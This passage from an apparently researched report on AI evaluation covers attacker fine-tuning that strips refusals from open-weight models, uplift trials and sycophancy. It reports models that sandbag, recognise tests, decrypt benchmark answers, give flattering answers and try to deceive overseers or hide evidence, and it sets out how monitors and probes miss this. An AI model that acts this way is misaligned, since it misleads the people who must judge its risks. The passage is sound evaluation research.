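Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, because attackers can do it too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's worst-case experiment with gpt-oss. It assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

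The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning with a web browser and specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it would not answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

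The hacking scores barely changed. On professional-level challenges the gain was within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Three further techniques added at most four percentage points each. The model had not been refusing these tasks to begin with, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses that more practice at hacking did little to fix, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

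OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, the two were about equal. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold even after the fine-tuning.

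This is much better evidence than a test of the released model alone, but Wallace and colleagues list several ways an attacker might still do better. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their harness was simple. They did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original model's training data. They thought small open models might eventually reach the High threshold if progress continued, so their reassuring result for gpt-oss may not hold for later open models.

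### How much effort is enough?

Testers who want to outdo likely attackers have to decide how hard those attackers would try. Google DeepMind's standard is the effort of a motivated bad actor. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that "a capable user would reasonably use". Both standards limit how much testers have to do, but they leave a lot open. A criminal with $10,000 and a government with hundreds of specialists may be equally motivated, and a test that matches what the criminal could do could fall far short of what the government could do.

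Wallace and colleagues specified their attacker's skills, access and budget more precisely, so other people can judge whether those assumptions are realistic. They also considered whether failed attempts would harm the attacker. They estimated that reaching a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking challenges would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker could make that many attempts in private when searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection when attacking a live system.

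State attackers are the hardest case. Barnett and Thiergart object that testers may not match governments whose best methods are secret. This applies even to OpenAI's experiment, since a government could spend far more than a few million dollars. The few countries with leading AI developers might gain little from gpt-oss, because they could train a comparable model themselves. That argument is much less convincing for a government that has skilled hackers and plenty of money but no such developer. Unless testers have evidence about what state attackers can do, they should probably say that their result doesn't cover such attackers.

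The results can also help testers decide when to stop. AISI now tests models at several budgets and looks for a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra computing no longer extends what the model can do. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring than one that is still rising, but it shows only that more tokens don't help with that harness. Glazunov and Brand estimate that GPT-4 Turbo's score on the old software-flaw test would probably have levelled off at around 50%, while their new harness raised it to 100%.

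### Why these bounds age

Suppose testers find that no attempt costing less than $10,000 succeeds at a dangerous task. This may be comforting if the likely attackers have only $1,000 to spend. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If an attempt costs C₀ now and the trend continues, its cost after t years will be:

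C(t) = C₀ / 13ᵗ

The $10,000 attempt would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. The attacker with $1,000 could afford it after about 11 months.

The rate is uncertain and varies between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year, for solving problems from one mathematics competition, to 1,000-fold a year, for the price per token at some levels of performance. After a year, the attempt would cost about $3,100 at the slowest of these rates and $10 at the fastest.

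These figures describe the cost of reaching a given level of performance with any model. Much of the fall in cost may come from newer models, which need their own tests, so the bound on the original model may stay valid for longer than the formula suggests. The original model still gets cheaper to use when computing costs fall, engineers find more efficient ways to run it, or the developer cuts the price. The falling cost is a particular problem for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them as they get cheaper to run.

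A better harness can make a bound out of date even if prices stay the same, as Glazunov and Brand's did within months of the original software-flaw test.

Testers can allow for falling prices by spending more than today's attackers would. If costs fall 13-fold a year, testers would need to spend about $130,000 today to match what an attacker could do with $10,000 in one year's time, and about $1.7 million to match what the same attacker could do in two. A developer might pay that for one especially dangerous task, but few outside evaluators could afford it for a hundred tasks.

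## Models that recognise they are being tested

About 590,000 diesel vehicles that Volkswagen sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, passed official emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road. Their software detected when they were being tested and only then turned the emissions controls fully on. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions of nitrogen oxides in normal driving at up to 40 times the legal standard. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the agency and its Californian counterpart uncovered the software after independent analysis. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

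The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly but wrongly assumed that a car runs the same way on a test bench as on a road. AI evaluators similarly assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in deployment, which may be wrong if the model can recognise the test.

The comparison is limited because Volkswagen wrote its software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A developer could still train a model to fail tests on purpose. Taylor and colleagues add that this could also happen by accident, for example if a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability merely hid it. Regulators could also check the cars easily by driving them. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA said it would no longer rely exclusively on laboratory tests, as NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported. AI evaluators have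 no equivalent check for a hazardous capability, because it would mean watching a model help with a real attack.

### Noticing a test and holding back

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It does not necessarily lead to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because a model can notice a test and still do its best. A model can also score low without sandbagging, because of a poor harness or a small budget, so testers cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model underperformed deliberately.

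Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured only whether models can recognise tests. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, and the record's score was the share of those answers that pointed to a test:

P(eval) = answers pointing to a test / questions asked

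The researchers used these scores to calculate the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect judgement would give 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

If the scores follow normal distributions, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 could correctly label about 81% of the tests and 81% of the real records. A model that deliberately underperformed whenever it labelled a task as a test would therefore also underperform in about a fifth of real use, and its users might notice.

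Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that models answer the questions honestly, which the researchers did not test.

Models also represent the difference internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But a model may not act on what it recognises. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being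 tested.

Developers can't easily remove a model's awareness of being tested through training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a short training run meant to reduce scheming. The researchers had filtered out the examples that showed this awareness, but it still rose during the run.

### What it means for claims about capability

For a capability claim, the main worry is a score that understates what the model can do. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) gives the example of a model with "very high risk" hacking abilities that underperforms on purpose, so evaluators class it as "medium risk".

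Apollo Research tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving models a reason to fail. In an early version of the test, a model took a ten-question multiple-choice exam in a subject such as biology and came across a note in which its developers said they would remove some of its knowledge if it did too well. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities. Apollo also found evidence of sandbagging in a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

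OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in Apollo's tests. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release or make it lose some of its abilities. It still answered every question correctly on two versions of the test. On a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. No earlier OpenAI model that Apollo tested had avoided sandbagging on all of these tasks. However, 52% of the samples from the third version showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, and in some it called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval". Such signs appeared in 0% of the control samples, where the model had no incentive to fail.

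These results are sound evidence of ability. GPT-5.5 answered the questions, so it can answer them, whatever it believed about the test. The results are much weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 would never sandbag, because a model that sometimes sandbags might not do so when it suspects that someone is checking for it.

The results on the other 48% of samples, where the model gave no sign of suspicion, are somewhat reassuring. Even if all its mistakes were in those samples, it got about 99.2% of them right, assuming that each sample counts equally. However, it may have been suspicious without mentioning it.

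Apollo was looking for signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, and the control questions contained nothing to suggest one, so the 0% doesn't mean that the model mistook them for ordinary use. The result is mildly reassuring for ordinary capability tests, which don't give the model a reason to fail. But a model might not need to be given a reason, because it could learn from its training data that developers restrict dangerous models.

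Some models sandbag even when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed by May 2026. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (planted opportunities to misbehave). It still took covert actions and sandbagged to preserve its deployment.

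Awareness can also make a score too high. BrowseComp tests how well models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised the test and decrypted the answers. In a test of a hazardous capability, a score that is too high may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. A score that is too low is worse, because the developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

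### What it means for claims about behaviour

Evaluation awareness undermines claims about a model's behaviour, such as that it won't deceive its users, more than claims about its abilities. A correct answer shows that a model has an ability even if the test is obviously artificial, but honest behaviour in such a test may not carry over to real use.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how common evaluation awareness may be. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs of awareness in each transcript, and a judge then gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings linked the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026)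 reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers of the system card can't tell whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of its transcripts, and awareness of being tested prevented any misbehaviour in 43% of them. If the model would otherwise have misbehaved as often in those transcripts as in the rest, the rate without awareness would be 1% divided by 0.57, or only about 1.75%. But awareness may be concentrated in the scenarios that tempt a model most, as it was in Apollo's test of GPT-5.5. The rate without awareness could then be many times higher, and the 43% figure would not be enough to calculate it.

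Other research has found effects in both directions. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* cites a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which reasoning about being evaluated made a model less likely to act covertly. It also cites 2026 work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read a scenario as a puzzle or a capture-the-flag exercise. The team wrote that the effect "depends on what the model thinks the environment is for".

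A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour, and that the size of this effect can differ sharply between successive models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat less if the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

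If these figures hold up, a test that both models recognised would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold while measuring Fable 5.1's almost correctly. This error would not cancel out when evaluators compared the two models, as many test flaws do, and it would make the newer model look much better than it is. Apollo made this kind of comparison in its overall verdict on GPT-5.5, which found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models. But GPT-5.5 showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 22.1% of all samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex.

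In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the only one of the 16 entries on its list without a finding. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes what is evidently the same case, saying that an outside evaluator declined because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Three months later, Apollo did report on Muse Spark, despite that model's record level of awareness of being tested. Apollo may have done so because Muse Spark misbehaved, which is worth reporting even if the model knew about the test. Good behaviour is much harder to interpret when a model recognises a test.

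According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, other reviewers of Opus 4.6 rated the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals "Uncertain", because honeypots reveal less about models that can recognise them. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that one limitation of its assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A developer might try to do without claims about behaviour altogether. Balesni and colleagues divide the risk from scheming into three parts:

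P(catastrophe) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it does)

Tests of behaviour help estimate the chance that a model able to scheme would do so. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that the science was too immature for a safety case to depend mainly on such tests. A developer can instead assume the worst and set that chance to 1. If there were a 10% chance that the model could scheme, and a 1% chance that scheming would lead to catastrophe, the risk would be at most 0.1%. However, capability tests supply much of the evidence for those two probabilities, and a model that can scheme may also be able to sandbag in those tests. Evaluators therefore have to deal with sandbagging even if they make no claim about how the model will behave.

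### What the remedies can detect

More realistic tests mainly help with claims about behaviour. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write the last reply in real conversations to estimate how often it would deceive users or produce forbidden content. The company also ran a similar test using records of coding agents at work internally. OpenAI calls the method for estimating forbidden content experimental. When it tried the method on GPT-5.4, the estimates sometimes differed significantly from the rates in that model's real conversations.

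It is also hard to remove every trace of how testers made a conversation. Li and colleagues found that every model they used as a judge rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini, even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the final messages. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models, but outside evaluators often don't have these. Igor Ivanov reports that his tests for scheming are indistinguishable from production data, so convincing tests are possible in at least some settings. Realism matters less in an ordinary capability test, since a virology exam can measure a model's knowledge without resembling a laboratory.

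Evaluators can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has shared this reasoning with METR and Apollo in evaluations since GPT-5, and Apollo used it to find signs that GPT-5.5 was aware of being tested. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. When Apollo tested models that don't reason before answering, fewer than 1% of responses mentioned a test, although the models' behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of being tested.

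Internal measurements can detect awareness of being tested that a model never puts into words. Researchers can also measure the effect of this awareness by suppressing its internal signals and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. When Hua and colleagues did this to a model they had trained to act differently in tests, it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Suppressing these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its rate of misaligned behaviour, but doing so in another model had little effect. Similar experiments could supply the missing estimate for Mythos 5.2, but they require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models rarely have.

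Probes can also give false alarms. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, a probe trained to detect deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tasks, but probes also flagged other models for harmless quirks. The team looking for sandbagging found it hard to know when to trust the results.

For capability claims, the most promising remedy is fine-tuning the model on the tasks being tested, which brought out the hidden abilities in the same contest. Both sandbagging models were versions of one open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The tasks also had clear right answers, so the method may work less well on open-ended work. Fine-tuning doesn't help with claims about behaviour, because training a model to act in a certain way can't show how it would have acted without that training.

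Blind trials like this contest are useful mainly as a test of the evaluators. The team that prepared the models knows which ones are sandbagging, so the evaluators' verdicts can be checked, which is impossible in a real evaluation because nobody knows for certain whether the model held back. To win, the searching team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless one was. It also had to give evidence that a referee could follow. In a practice round with simpler models, it missed one of the two sandbagging models, and it did worse in the main contest.

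The two rounds used only ten models, too few for a reliable error rate. Taylor and colleagues also think models that learn to sandbag on their own could be easier to catch than the prepared ones if they reason openly about their strategy, or harder if they adapt to resist the testers.

METR wrote that it might become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had found a higher rate of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to deceive people or get around restrictions, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI monitored its own use of the model extensively and told METR about incidents. METR considers it impossible to check in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation whether models are merely getting better at evading such monitoring, because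 this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

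## From test tasks to real-world harm

A test can produce accurate scores and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what people use it to judge. A written driving exam, for example, measures knowledge of traffic rules well but is a poor guide to whether someone can park. The gap between what is measured and what is judged is wider in biology, where evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Instead, they measure how well the model answers questions, how convincing a plan looks to experts, or how well volunteers do harmless laboratory work.

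A proxy task can understate or overstate the danger a model poses. A model may fail a task that is harder than the real one and still be dangerous, or pass an easier task and still be of little use to an attacker. A single test can err in both directions. Anthropic acknowledges that the scoring of one automated biology test it ran on Claude Mythos 5.1 may exclude some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would not, and it plans to drop the test.

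### Question sets

The cheapest tests are sets of questions that specialists write, and models now do very well on them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. All 13 scored above the human expert reference score of 31%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored highest at 61%. On the text-only questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

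These scores don't mean the models are better virologists than the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts taking such tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. The tests also supply the statements to choose from, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it. On the other hand, a model gets no credit unless it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones, and an attacker could benefit from an answer that was mostly right. Question sets also don't measure what someone might achieve over hours of conversation with a model.

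Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. Beam could receive this rating despite its high scores because several of those models score about as high. This may be a fair way to judge one release, but if every developer reasons like this, open models could become steadily more dangerous without any single release appearing to add much risk.

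Agentic tests come closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets tasks that require both biology and software skills, and leading models already match or exceed experts on it. In the same study, an OpenAI model wrote a protocol for one routine task and ran it on a robot in a real laboratory. However, the benchmark measures what a model can do by itself, and much of the concern in biology is about what a person could do with a model's help.

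### Trials with and without a model

Uplift trials address that concern directly. Four recent ones gave participants very different tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by having biologists write a virology protocol. Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems to solve at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus.

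In the table, a 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. All the comparison groups had internet access but no model.

| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write an attack plan (biology only) | 139 people with a little biology training | No "material uplift" |
| Write a virology protocol | 12 PhD-level biologists with the model, 6 without | An average of 4.3 critical failures out of 18 with the model, significantly better than without it |
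| Solve biology problems at a computer | 57 novices | 4.16 times more accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Complete a series of laboratory tasks | 153 novices | 5.2% succeeded with models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

Amazon's researchers counted an effect as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to improve an existing plan. Only the effect on radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second round of tests.

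This strict standard makes false alarms rare, but a real effect can easily fall short of it, so "no material uplift" doesn't mean no uplift. One strength of the study is that the experts who scored the plans did not know which ones came from people with access to the model. But they had to guess whether a plan would work, since nobody could carry it out. They also judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in 19% of the biology plans written with its help. Instruction of that quality may add little if people can find the same information online, so the results would have looked much more alarming without a comparison group.

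In Anthropic's virology trial, graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The best protocol had two, so none would have worked as written. But someone with more time might correct some of the mistakes, so a falling count is still a warning sign. Participants using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

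The trial was too small for precise comparisons. The text of the system card doesn't give an average for the six people without a model or an interval for the difference. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor, Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days to finish instead of three, which could explain the difference, but so could chance, since each group had only ten people.

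The computer and laboratory trials seem to contradict each other, although both mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect, and novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Their design has weaknesses. They randomly assigned only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, most of whom did one task each. The other ten did all the question sets, alternating between working with and without models. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

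In the laboratory, 4 of 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without. But 68.8% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, and the share who reached each intermediate step was higher with models in almost every case. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

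Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys hands-on skills better than text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital than for physical work. This is plausible, but the laboratory trial may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

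### How a small trial can miss a large effect

Suppose ten novices try a task with a model and ten try it without, and two people in each group succeed. It looks as if the model makes no difference. The ratio of the two success rates is 1, but with so few people it is very uncertain. Statisticians usually estimate the uncertainty in the logarithm of this ratio from the number of successes (2 and 2) and the size of each group (10 and 10):

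standard error ≈ √(1/2 − 1/10 + 1/2 − 1/10) ≈ 0.894

The 95% interval for the ratio then runs from e^(−1.96 × 0.894) to e^(1.96 × 0.894), or about 0.17 to 5.8. The approximation is rough for groups this small, but the result is clearly compatible with a model that makes success several times as likely.

If the model really raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. For a harder task, where the model raised the success rate from 5% to 15%, evaluators would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

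Hong and colleagues had this problem even though their trial was the largest of its kind. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have required about 75 people per group. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result makes a fivefold increase unlikely but is compatible with models more than doubling the success rate. Hong and colleagues also warn against using this result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools might help novices more.

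Developers' own trials are often much smaller. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet.

Some researchers think evaluators should not aim for statistical power in their trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for detailed descriptions of how people use a model, partly because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. These descriptions can show why a model does or doesn't help. But developers have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which requires some idea of how large the effect is. There is also little agreed guidance on how to run these trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the evaluation of advanced AI as having "virtually no established standards of best practice".

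### Where Anthropic drew the line

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold, so it calls its decision conservative. The model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 0.221. It also scored above Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on two longer virology tasks, but none of these results prove that a novice could succeed in a laboratory.

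Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. The company relied heavily on expert judgement to reach this conclusion. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, built on weak premises without challenging them, and presented guesses as firm figures.

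Some of the evidence pointed the other way. In one exercise, teams of biologists and skilled AI users planned a crop's defence against a hypothetical disease. When Anthropic ran it with Mythos 5, two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists. With Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not directly measure how much the model helped. Each run also involved only five or six teams.

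In explaining its decision on Mythos 5, Anthropic argued that AI's abilities in real settings tend to lag behind its test scores. Anthropic knows this mainly from software engineering but believes it also applies to biology. The laboratory trial gives this view some support. But nobody knows how much to discount a score, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to discount it too much.

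The verdict also depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. In April 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave such help, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June the definition required a model to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet this definition, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Under the April wording, Mythos 5 might have met the threshold on the same evidence.

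*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post by outside reviewers, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls below CB-2 but criticises the evidence. It objects that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. It also estimates that human participants in one automated design test had two to ten times the resources the model had, so the model's score may be too low. Anthropic was itself modestly less confident in its assessment because its experts tested a version without safeguards, which probably had worse weaknesses than the final model.

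### Why hacking is easier to test

Testers can often watch a model carry out the kind of hacking they are worried about and quickly see whether it worked. They can also use the same software that real targets run. Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic decided not to make it generally available largely because of such abilities. Real attackers look for such flaws too, so there is little doubt that the test measures the right skill. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic could not check whether Mythos 5's designs would work.

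Breaking into a whole organisation is harder to imitate. A practice range may have no defenders to notice the intrusion, lock accounts or disconnect machines. A model whose activity is easy to detect could therefore succeed there but fail against a well-defended bank. Its success on the range would be more worrying for a small hospital with no security staff. A range can also be harder than a real attack, for example if it requires a sophisticated exploit when a real attacker could trick an employee into giving away a password.

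Evaluators can reduce these errors by adding monitoring and human defenders to the range and counting an attack as a failure if the defenders stop it. Biology evaluators can run larger and longer laboratory trials, but they can't make them fully realistic without asking people to produce something dangerous.

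## Failures nobody tested for, and changes after the test

A hacking test with live defenders is more realistic than one without, but it still tests only for hacking. An evaluation can miss harm because a hazard wasn't on the testers' list, because they tested a known hazard in the wrong setting, or because the system changed after the test.

### A hazard missing from the list

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

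OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several checks the company had run. Automated tests covered maths, coding and conversation. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do, but also answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old version. The results generally looked good.

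None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and discourages sycophancy in its published rules for model behavior. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. This was weak evidence, since people often like flattery. The same bias affected the training that the user trial was supposed to check, because OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals for training the model to prefer some replies over others. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

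The fault came to light through use, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

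Outside evaluators would probably have missed the problem too, because most of their tests concern hacking, biology and autonomous work. Government tests can be even narrower. The voluntary pre-release tests that the US government finalised in August 2026 cover only cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI has since begun adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Such tests are easy to add once a hazard is known, but a list of tests that grows in response to past failures may not cover the next one.

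### Capabilities with no known limit

Sometimes evaluators have listed a hazard, but nobody can say in advance how far the capability might go. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company to mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses had always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

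Both companies tested their models' cryptographic skills before release. But a question set needs answers that the testers know, so it couldn't cover a weakness nobody had discovered. The testers had to let the models look for one and see how far they got.

This kind of search can continue after a model's launch. In an earlier case, in July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used the already launched Claude Mythos Preview to find two new cryptographic attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use, but they showed that people could do more with an existing model than had been demonstrated.

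Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that models may develop abilities that evaluators considered implausible, partly because models learn from different material than people do. They suggested that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that humans miss. Even fine-tuning can't reliably bring out such abilities, because nobody has correct examples to train on, so evaluation is weakest for tasks that no human has done.

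Finding the cryptographic weaknesses before release was still very useful. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and began strengthening the safeguards on their models. They also brought forward their own systems' move to the newer cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### Agents that behave differently in groups

Evaluators usually test one copy of a model working alone, but companies increasingly run groups of agents that read and build on each other's work. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that testing a lone agent can be a poor guide to how a group will behave.

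In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

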